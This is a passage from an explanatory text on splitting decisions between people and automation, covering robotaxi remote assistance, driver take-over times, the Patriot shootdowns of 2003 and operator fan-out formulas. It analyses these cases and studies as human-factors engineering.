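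Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies automation, used the distinction to recommend how to divide tasks between people and computers in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014). Skill-based control means repeatedly measuring and correcting an error, which computers do faster than people and without tiring, provided that the sensors work. Rule-based work is also a candidate for automation if the rules are complete and the computer can reliably recognise when each applies. For knowledge-based work, Cummings would have computers gather and filter information and leave the decision to a person. She added a fourth category, expertise, for the judgement that people develop by dealing with many uncertain situations. The more uncertainty a task involves, the more it needs a person, because uncertainty makes sensors less trustworthy and rules less likely to fit.

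Lane keeping is the easiest task to assign to the machine, but even this depends on conditions. When snow hides the markings, the driver has to infer the lane from tyre tracks and the gap between the verges, which is closer to reasoning than to steering.

Even a short rule can be hard for a machine to apply. California law tells drivers to treat a junction as an all-way stop when its traffic signal has lost power. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that when a power failure darkened signals in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis froze and blocked other cars, which it attributes to confusion over the missing lights. To apply the rule, a vehicle has to establish that the signal is dead and not hidden behind a lorry, then take turns with drivers who may have forgotten the rule or be ignoring it. Most of the difficulty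 in this example lies in meeting Cummings's condition that the computer must recognise when a rule applies.

Following a police officer's hand signals is harder. The officer's directions override the lights, but the vehicle must work out that a person in a dark jacket is an officer, that the wave is meant for it and not for the van behind, and that a flat palm means "stop" and not "slow down". Human drivers settle much of this by making eye contact with the officer, which a driverless car cannot do. A remote assistant will usually understand the gesture better than the software does, but cannot make eye contact either and sees only what the cameras send.

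Handling an unfamiliar emergency scene, with a fire engine across two lanes, hoses on the road and people walking about, is clearly a knowledge-based task, and companies do bring people in to help. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked self-driving companies how they use remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave an unusual road closure as its example of a situation that benefits from human judgement (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Motional, a robotaxi company, said that at an emergency scene its remote staff may direct a vehicle to move or to stop safely while they assess the scene. Waymo described a "spectrum of complexity" in its remote tasks, from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle, with agents certified for each type of request. Only its most senior team handles collisions and the conversations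 with police, riders and towing firms that follow.

At all three companies, the software still performs the manoeuvre, while the person interprets the scene and suggests where the vehicle should go. Like the levels of automation, the scheme therefore works better when applied to parts of a decision than to whole situations. A designer who assigns "emergency scenes" to people still has to specify which parts the person handles.

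### What learned software has changed

When Cummings wrote, computers mostly followed rules that engineers had written. Driving software in 2026 relies heavily on machine learning, and in "end-to-end" systems a single trained network turns sensor data into a planned path. Such a network may handle a situation that no rule covers if its training included thousands of similar ones, but with few examples it may mishandle even a situation that has a clear rule.

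In its reply to Markey, Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were for help with unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 the share was about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. Obstacle requests went from nine for every request of another kind to about one for every 16, making them about 140 times rarer relative to the rest. Part of that could come from growth in the other requests, for example if the cars now work in busier pick-up areas, and Motional gives only shares, not counts. But without any improvement in the software, the other requests would have had to grow about 140-fold, which is hard to believe.

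Driving around a double-parked van was once a standard example of a task that needed human judgement. The software now mostly handles it, and other tasks are still shifting the same way. Motional explains that the plans its staff review can become training data, so answering a request now helps remove the need for similar requests later. Waymo told Markey that its cars make materially fewer requests per mile than they used to, though it treats the figures as trade secrets. It also said that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests by itself before an agent answers. A request is therefore weak evidence that the software cannot handle a situation, since the purpose is often only to get a second opinion.

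In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that end-to-end systems are likely to have trouble with fairly rare situations that have their own driving rules. Drivers who halt at a stop sign on a post can go when the way is clear, but they must stay stopped when the same sign is folded out from the side of a school bus or held by a crossing guard. A network trained on far more signs on posts than on buses may wrongly treat the two alike. Koopman says that this is a general expectation and that nobody has yet established the root cause of the school-bus incidents.

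If he is right, learned software has changed both where Cummings's boundary between machine and human tasks lies and what determines it. Whether a task follows rules is now a weaker predictor of whether software can do it than how often similar cases occur in the training data and whether the software can detect cases outside that data. Without that ability to detect unfamiliar cases, the software can misread a scene with full confidence and send no request for help, however good the operators in the control room are.

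### How people react to complexity

In many vehicles, the person on board can change the division of responsibility at any moment by switching the automation off, and their reasons may have little to do with how well it is performing. The discussion so far has assumed that a designer makes the division.

For *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) put 16 people aged 19 to 31 in a driving simulator with SAE Level 3 automation. Each participant made one drive through a city. Some stretches of road were quiet, with pedestrians only on the pavements. On others, a construction zone with moving workers forced traffic to merge left. Participants could switch the automation on or off once it became available. The experimenters paused the drive at certain junctions and asked participants to rate their trust in the automation, the risk of an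 accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100. The automation made no mistakes during the drive, but the experimenters did not tell participants this.

The researchers then fitted a small model to each person. Trust one second from now depends on trust now and on whether the car is in a construction zone:

*T*(*k* + 1) = *a* × *T*(*k*) + *b* × *d*(*k*) + *c*

Here *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, *a* is how strongly trust persists, *b* is the effect of complexity, and *c* is a steady drift. Perceived risk and workload follow equations of the same form. Each person has a threshold for each of the three. The model predicts that a person will use the automation if their trust or workload is above its threshold, or if their perceived risk is below its threshold.

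Among the nine people whose ratings the model fitted well, *b* was on average negative for trust and positive for risk and workload, meaning that in construction zones they trusted the automation less, felt in more danger and found the drive more demanding. The effect builds up over time. If *a* were 0.98 and *b* were −0.01, ten seconds in the zone would lower trust by about 9 points on the 100-point scale. Someone who started just above their trust threshold would then take over if their perceived risk was also too high.

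Trust helped to explain switching for nine of the 16 participants and perceived risk for five, with two people in both groups. Workload mattered for only one. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that watching the car with no other task was not demanding enough to make people want its help. No threshold explained switching for the other four people. When fitted to the first half of a drive, the model predicted whether the automation was on in the second half with more than 80% accuracy for four of the seven people tested.

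The study had few participants and fitted a model to each separately, so it cannot establish how much less people in general rely on automation when a road gets complicated. Its more useful result is that people lost trust in the automation in construction zones even though it made no errors there. They were judging how hard the scene looked. That reaction would be sensible if the software did get worse among cones and workers, but if it handles them well, drivers may take over exactly where it would have helped them most.

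Operators who direct machines from a desk face a related choice about how much work to hand over. In *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation*, Brown, Folger and colleagues (2021) studied this choice using C3Fire, a game in which the player moves fire engines and water trucks around a map to put out a forest fire. The 20 participants were officers and civilian staff at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Each worked by text message with what they believed was an automated agent but was actually a researcher in another room following a script.

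Participants played three ten-minute rounds, and the agent became more capable each time:

| Round | What the "automation" could do | Median messages sent to it | Tasks handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refill one truck per request | 14 | Median of 14 |
| 2 | Refill two in a row, and warn when a truck was low | 15 | Significantly more than in round 1 |
| 3 | Refill three in a row, and propose further refills for a "y" or "n" | 15 | Median of 20.5, not significantly more than in round 2 |

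People sent about as many messages as before, but each message covered more work. Their reported workload did not clearly fall, though the ratings are hard to interpret because a second fire broke out three minutes into each round and some participants in one group never noticed it. Those participants reported less and less workload as the round went on, although part of the forest was burning. In the other group, researchers pointed out the second fire to anyone who had missed it by the fifth minute, and workload then rose in much the same way in all three rounds.

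Brown and colleagues wanted to study the effect of difficulty as well as automation, but the rounds were equally difficult because they used the same map, turned by 90 degrees. Everyone also played the rounds in the same order, so some of the increase in handovers may come from practice. The experiment couldn't show which kinds of task participants would rather give away, because the script limited the agent to refilling trucks, a routine job with a clear end. The person always decided where to fight the fire. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that people hand over more simple work when each handover takes less effort, and that they don't necessarily end up with attention to spare.

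### A yes-or-no question in Austin

Asking a person to type "y" or "n", as in the last round of C3Fire, is an attractive way to involve them because the machine frames the question and the answer takes one keystroke. A robotaxi in Austin, Texas, used the same method on the morning of 12 January 2026. The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

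At about 7:55 a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The street has two lanes in each direction and no central divider, and Texas law required traffic to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

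The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed in all, and none hit anyone.

Under Cummings's scheme, this is close to an ideal task for a machine, because the rule is written down and the signals are bright, standardised and designed to be noticed. The machine applied the rule at first, and the person then gave it the wrong information. Human drivers at the scene were no more reliable. Five passed the same bus, although they may have been ignoring the signals rather than misreading them.

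The NTSB has not determined why the agent said "No". Several things could have made the question harder than it looks. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "no" to either gives the same answer. Flashing lights are dark for part of every cycle, so a still image or a stuttering video can make them look off. Other cars were driving past, which would suggest at a glance that nothing required them to stop. The wording also gave no indication of how the car would use the answer. By Wood's count, the task is tiny, with one act and a few cues. Nearly all of the complexity comes from the uncertainty of the remote view, which the person who wrote the prompt may never have had to deal with.

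The usual safeguard was also of little use here. Waymo stressed in its reply to Markey that its software stays in control and can refuse unsafe suggestions. This protects against an unsafe suggested path, because the car can check the path against its own sensors and wait if a cyclist appears. But in this case the car asked about a fact because it was not sure what it was seeing, so it had less to check the answer against.

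It could still have given the answer less weight. Suppose the software thinks it 80% likely that the signals are active, and that agents answer this kind of question correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17,

or about one in six. If the company regards passing a loading bus as a thousand times worse than waiting for no reason, the car should move only when that probability is below about one in 1,000. For a single "No" to bring it that low, agents would have to be wrong no more than about once in 4,000 answers. An agent who is right 95% of the time is a real help in choosing between two lanes, and far from good enough to release a car past a school bus. This is where severity has to enter the design separately from complexity. The car could keep waiting until its own sensors register that the stop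 arms have folded in, or it could need two people to agree before it moves.

A different fault had produced similar violations the previous autumn. According to Waymo's recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* on the website CarComplaints, engineers had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that had stopped for a bus could therefore classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Stopping for a school bus and keeping out of its way are both reasonable rules, but nobody had made sure that the car would follow the right one when they conflicted. Rule-based work is safe to automate only when someone has made sure that the right rule takes priority in a conflict.

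Waymo finished updating its cars in November 2025, about eight weeks before the morning in Austin. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that by late January its cars had improperly passed school buses in the city at least two dozen times, at least four of them after the update. The company maintained that it performs better around school buses than human drivers do, but Koopman's rough estimate is that its record is perhaps ten times worse. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of came afterwards. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

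If neither the machine nor the remote person can yet make a decision reliably enough, the company can plan its routes and hours so that the decision seldom comes up. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman mentions a milder version, in which the cars would use bus-tracking apps to stay away from the buses.

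## Operational tempo: how much time a decision allows

A person can be far better than the software at a decision but answer too late to be useful. Before comparing the abilities of person and software, designers can add up the time a person would need and check whether the total fits within the time available.

### The time-budget inequality

A person can make a decision in time only if

*L*₁ + *N* + *U* + *D* + *A* + *L*₂ ≤ *B*

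Here *N*, *U*, *D* and *A* are the times the person needs to notice that something needs attention, understand it, decide what to do and act. *L*₁ is the delay before the camera images reach them, and *L*₂ the delay before their command reaches the vehicle. Both are zero for someone on board. *B* is the time budget. If a vehicle travelling at speed *v* detects an obstacle at distance *d* and needs a distance *s* to stop, then

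*B* = (*d* − *s*) / *v*

For the truck and the van, this gives (200 − 100) / 25, or four seconds.

A child stepping into the road allows much less time. If a car is travelling at 17 mph (7.6 metres a second) when a child comes out from between parked cars 10 metres ahead, braking hard at 7 metres per second squared stops it in 4.1 metres. The time budget is therefore (10 − 4.1) / 7.6, or about 0.8 seconds. A remote driver whose link takes 0.15 seconds each way has about half a second left for everything else. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average response times from experiments in which drivers took back control from automation. The shortest was 0.69 seconds, which is longer than the remote driver has, so the software has to brake.

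A planned exit from the operational design domain gives the driver far more time. Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) alerts its driver 1.5 km before the end of the stretch of motorway its software can handle. The car needs 125 metres to stop gently, so the driver has (1,500 − 125) / 25 = 55 seconds to take over. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. Most drivers would therefore be in control well before the deadline, and the car could still stop if the driver had fallen asleep.

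If the car has already stopped behind a blocked lane, the formula no longer applies, because nothing is getting closer. The time budget then depends on the consequences of waiting. A company might want the car moving within two minutes, before traffic backs up, and a remote assistant can easily answer in that time. But if an ambulance comes up behind, the budget shrinks to the seconds before it arrives. A truck standing in a live motorway lane at night has even less time, because traffic approaches from behind at 25 metres a second or more.

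Designers can change some of these time budgets. The motorway exit allows 55 seconds only because the software checks its map that far ahead. If roadworks had moved the boundary and nobody had updated the map, the same handover could come with a few seconds' warning.

### How fast drivers take back control

Zhang and colleagues drew on 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, who all used automation at SAE Level 2 or above. They measured take-over time from the alert, or from the event itself if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 mean take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Their standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes how much the means vary between experimental conditions, not how much individual drivers vary.

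Comparing pairs of conditions within the same experiment gives the best evidence of what makes people faster or slower:

| Comparison | Change in mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around, instead of none* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
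| An alert, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second take-over, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration, instead of a visual alert only* | −1.41 s |

The comparisons marked with an asterisk are based on five or fewer experiments. Age made no consistent difference, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people aged about 70.

The time budget has the most awkward effect for designers, because drivers who have more time respond more slowly, using some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. An earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found average take-over times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. These averages reflect how urgent drivers thought the situation was as well as how fast they could act, so a designer cannot use 2.72 seconds in the inequality as a fixed human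 limit.

Averages also hide the slow responses that cause crashes. Suppose that take-over times in some car average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and follow the skewed (log-normal) pattern common in response times. About one take-over in 140 would then exceed a budget of seven seconds, even though that budget is more than twice the average. The real share could be higher, because the published averages leave out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to recommend a safe budget. Earlier reviewers did suggest figures. One pair considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another team thought ten seconds seemed adequate.

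The experiments may also make people look quicker than they would be on the road. In 92 of the 129, participants experienced more than one condition, so many of them had practised. Someone whose car has driven itself uneventfully for months is like a first-time participant, who responds about a second more slowly than a practised one. Only five of the experiments used a real car. People in a simulator know that they can't get hurt, which could instead make them respond more slowly than they would in real danger. Zhang and colleagues think that the direction of an effect, such as holding a phone making responses slower, is more likely to carry over to real roads than the exact number of seconds.

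### Hands on the wheel and awareness of the road

Take-over time ends with the driver's first input, which many researchers define as a two-degree turn of the steering wheel or a 10% press of the brake pedal. A driver can do either before regaining situation awareness, so someone who wrenches the wheel in a panic has a shorter take-over time than someone who looks first. Zhang and colleagues note that drivers in several experiments responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering severely, when time budgets were short and workload was high. They suggest that a short take-over time may be a sign of danger, because it tends to occur when the driver has to swerve or brake hard.

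Drivers can take longer to move their hands back to the wheel than to perceive and process the alert, according to separate work by Zhang. But drivers who have processed the alert understand only that they need to take over, and may still know little about what is happening on the road.

How much the driver has to understand depends on what they are going to do. A driver who looks up from a film to find two crashed cars blocking the lane can brake in a straight line knowing little more than that something is ahead. To change lanes, they also have to know whether there is a car alongside and how fast the one behind it is coming. The *U* in the inequality is therefore larger for a lane change, and a time budget long enough for braking may be too short to change lanes safely. In the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their data, having to allow for other road users raised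 the average take-over time from 2.15 to 2.58 seconds. These times cover only the period until the driver's first input.

Designers could reduce the problem by having the car start braking as it sounds the alert, which gives the driver more time to look around. Zhang and colleagues favour longer-range sensors, radio links between vehicles, and training drivers to take over, and expect less from new kinds of alert. They also want handheld devices banned wherever an urgent take-over is possible.

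### Waiting for approval or acting unless vetoed

When time is short, the designer also has to decide what the machine does if the operator doesn't answer. The usual choice is between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. The machine waits for approval at level 5 (management by consent) and acts unless a person vetoes the action at level 6 (management by exception).

If the person always answers in time, the two arrangements give the same result. As the time budget shrinks, more and more answers come too late. Consent then turns into never acting, and exception turns into always acting. Which is better depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is right, *M* the loss from failing to take a right action, and *F* the loss from taking a wrong one. When the person cannot answer in time, exception does better on average if

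*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

For emergency braking, *M* is very large and *F* is usually small. If hitting a child is 10,000 times worse than stopping for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance of a child being there exceeds about one in 10,000. Nobody seriously proposes that the car should ask permission first. *F* is also smaller than *M* for many other fast decisions, so designers tend to move from consent to exception as events speed up.

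With weapons, both losses can be terrible. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Slow human approval played no part in the failure, but the deaths show how serious a missed interception can be.

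The main objection to management by exception is that a veto gives the operator no control if there is too little time to use it. The inequality supports this objection, because an operator who wants to veto an action still has to notice it, understand it, decide and act. Moving from consent to exception gives them no extra time and only changes what happens when time runs out. If a missile battery needs a decision in three seconds and its operator needs ten, the operator cannot use the veto but may still have to answer for not using it. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, makes a related distinction in *Controlling armed robots* between control in accord with human intent and the "illusion of control". American policy requires "positive human control" of automated weapons, but Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot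 Wars* that nobody has ever clearly defined it and that in practice it can mean little more than a "warm body" at the console.

Operators who had to approve each interception could not keep up with an enemy firing many ballistic missiles at once, and Hawley accepts that defence against such an attack needs a high level of automation. Defenders of management by exception can also argue that people exercise their control earlier, when there is time to think. Commanders choose when to switch on the automatic mode, against which kinds of target and in which airspace. Designers can also give operators more time to veto a shot. Patriot's operators, for example, can abort a missile after launch.

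People can control a system by setting it up in advance only if they know roughly what it will encounter and how it will react. The people running Patriot in Iraq in 2003 lacked that knowledge.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot can run in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, a form of management by consent, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where a friendly aircraft can resemble a threat. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot faced Scuds, because intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too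 little time for a person to take part directly. Hawley thinks the Army came out of that war trusting the automatic mode too much. He warned against relying on it in a 1992 paper that he did not publish at the time.

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's accident summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, as it began its descent. The symbol on the battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They interrogated it electronically for a friendly identification code and got no reply, almost certainly because the Tornado's transponder had failed without warning the aircrew. The battery crew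 then launched a missile in what they believed was self-defence.

The crew fired after the machine made the identification. The British Board of Inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, which is longer than the split second usually pictured. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the time from classification to destruction as three minutes. A minute is long enough for a radio call, but the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. No one had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. In terms of the inequality, the crew had time to decide and act, but could not get the information they needed to understand.

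The crew had only a minute to decide, but they still did not need to rush. The Board thought that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Board listed this training as a contributory cause, along with the rules of engagement, the airspace arrangements and the failed transponder. It also criticised the Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which had been chosen long before the war and under no time pressure. They covered missiles from all over the world, but the Board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

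After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. Hawley describes how units left it in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track on the radar. The battalion-level officer in charge ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile flew toward the false target, detected a US Navy F-18 with its own seeker, and destroyed it.

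While the launchers were on standby, the automatic system could not fire without human consent, but the officer gave that consent through what looked like a routine change of status. He had the authority to prevent the shot and gave it up without realising. A design that separated readying the launchers from consenting to fire would have let him do the first without the second.

US Central Command's investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But in the F-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and a clear example of hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew knew they were shooting at an aircraft, and he writes that people in both cases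 did what the Army had trained them to do.

There was more agreement about the system itself. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot a substantial success for shooting down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. But MIT Technology Review reports that the panel also criticised Patriot's operating method, which was largely automatic and relied on operators' trust in the software. That method suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch. According to SpaceNews's summary of the panel's findings, Patriot had too much autonomy and its troops should have played a larger part in choosing targets. Hawley thinks the Army trusted the system naively, prepared its crews poorly and did not grasp that supervising a nearly autonomous weapon is a different job from operating one. A general described the supervisor's day to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours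 and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also thinks the automatic mode gave operators too few points at which they could influence a decision short of switching it off.

*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the military buys software. Operators usually can comment only at the end of development, when changing the basic design is too expensive. This explanation fits the classification criteria in the Tornado case and the launcher controls in the F-18 case, but the Army was still responsible for choosing the automatic mode.

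The US Air Force's response to the second shootdown shows the opposite danger. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for the batteries to get authorisation. Requiring it at that tempo meant, in effect, that Patriot would not fire. By luck, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at the coalition, so the restriction did no harm.

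### How much a remote link's delay matters

For people who work at a distance, the inequality includes the two transmission delays, and in 2026 these became a political dispute. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report based on replies from seven American self-driving companies, warns that delays of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It gives these one-way figures:

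| Company | Delay between vehicle and remote staff |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms (median) |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back to it |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figures given |

Waymo's letter to Markey predates the report, so it does not directly address the 300-millisecond claim, but it does contain the company's case. Waymo says its software keeps driving while it waits for advice, and its requests are not meant to help avoid collisions. It puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", most of which is presumably spent reading the question and looking at the images. Using the overseas centres adds a tenth of a second each way, which together would make up 4% of a five-second response.

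The Markey report largely accepts the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. It states that neither research nor any federal standard has identified a delay that would make remote assistance dangerous. The 300-millisecond figure concerns remote driving, where delay matters directly because the driver is always steering by an old picture. At 50 km/h a car travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds. The report doesn't specify whether the figure is one-way or round-trip, so it is hard to compare with the companies' one-way delays. The gap in the table that matters most is Tesla's, because Tesla told Markey that its staff may, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. At that speed the car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which is a lot beside a parked car or a pedestrian. Tesla says that remote driving can begin only when the car is stationary, and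 that the system checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands.

Waymo also argued that physical distance matters less than the route data takes through the network, since its two US centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office replied that the overseas delay is two-thirds longer, which it thinks undermines the claim. The longer delay weakens the claim only a little, because Waymo did not say distance was irrelevant, and an ocean crossing usually lengthens the network route too.

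A better test for remote assistance is whether the answer will still be true when the vehicle uses it. A lane blocked by a fallen tree will still be blocked in ten seconds, so a slow answer does no harm. But whether a cyclist is about to enter that lane can change within one second, so a remote assistant should not have to judge it. Companies can therefore tolerate a delay of several seconds if they limit requests to things that change slowly and leave the rest to the vehicle. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with their surroundings. A similar safeguard at Waymo did not stop the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, which Markey's office cites, though nobody has established whether delay contributed to that error.

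Markey's office also reads the companies' emergency plans as an admission that a car depends on timely remote help if it stops when it loses its connection. Interiano, replying for Aurora, cites the same behaviour as proof of the opposite, because a truck that gets no answer must still be safe and does something like pulling off the freeway. A vehicle that can always reach a safe stop alone needs the connection to finish its journey but not to protect anyone. The senator's office is right that this assumes the vehicle can find somewhere safe to stop. A car that stops across the entrance to a fire station is in a stable state but still needs human help quickly.

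### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a queue of five cars waiting at a stop sign on the other side of the street. The girl got out of the last car, went round its front and ran into the road between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo, approaching at 17 mph, braked, struck her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

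Up to that point, the car had to detect the girl, predict where she was going and brake on its own, and no remote assistant could have contributed in time. Waymo says that its collision alerts are designed to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, but they are sent after the impact. The remote assistant, in Novi, Michigan, then called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Those tasks allowed seconds or minutes, and they suited a person because they involved talking to an emergency dispatcher and choosing where to put a car at the scene of an accident.

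The car's speed was a separate decision, and it determined how much time the software had to respond. The car was travelling at 17 mph, which was legal because it was about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone and the limit there was 25 mph. The NTSB has not published how far away the girl was when she came into view, nor has it determined the cause. But in the earlier example, with a child appearing 10 metres ahead, slowing from 17 to 10 mph would raise the time budget from 0.8 to 1.9 seconds. Engineers can program the car in advance to slow down wherever parked or queuing cars could hide a child outside a school. They have months to make that decision and can reasonably be held responsible for it.

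## Operational tempo: how many vehicles one person can handle

A remote assistant might take 20 seconds to respond to the request from the truck at the road closure, which is quick enough for a truck that has already stopped. But if the company's next truck reaches the closure five seconds later and sends the same request, the assistant won't start reading it for another 15 seconds, and a third truck will wait even longer. An operator responsible for several vehicles can therefore make each decision quickly but still respond late to many requests. The number of vehicles one person can handle depends on how often each one needs attention and for how long.

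### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived the usual formula for fan-out. The neglect time *NT* ends when a robot's performance (its speed towards a goal, for example) drops below a minimum that the designer has chosen, and the operator then spends the interaction time *IT* getting it going again. Each robot therefore takes up this share of the operator's time:

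*IT* / (*NT* + *IT*)

Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole of the operator's time:

*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Suppose a delivery robot runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. Each robot takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so the operator can handle ten robots. While the operator helps one, the other nine are running, and the "+ 1" counts the one being helped. A car with a remote driver has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is one.

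A company can raise fan-out without getting more work done. If the robots travel at half speed, they take about twice as long to reach the next obstacle, so neglect time rises to 18 minutes and fan-out to 19. At any moment 18 of the 19 slow robots are moving, compared with nine of the ten fast ones, but they cover the same total distance because each moves at half the speed. Making robots more capable can also backfire if it makes them harder to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can reason for itself for a long time but accepts instructions only in formal logic. Writing those instructions could take the operator longer than the robot's independence saves.

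Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. A robot that stops at every tree can run unattended for less time in a dense wood than in an open one, even with the same software. A fan-out figure therefore means little unless the company also states where and when it applies.

Users' distrust of a robot also shortens its measured neglect time, because they step in before the robot needs them. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, criticises the established fan-out models for failing to separate what the robot can do from how the person behaves, and considers their predictions too optimistic. Interaction time is just as hard to measure, because nobody can observe when an operator starts thinking about a particular robot. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore measure fan-out directly and calculate the interaction effort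 from it.

The basic idea has some experimental support. Olsen and Goodrich describe a test in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot remotely. When the robot did more of the driving, people completed many more problems and performed slightly better. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) applied the same reasoning to operators who use their free time to direct more robots.

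### The cost of waiting

The formula gives ten robots only if they need help one after another, and if the operator always notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a wait time *WT* for when they don't:

*FO* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

With nine minutes of neglect time and one minute of interaction, adding one minute of waiting per interaction reduces fan-out from 10 vehicles to 9 / 2 + 1, or 5.5.

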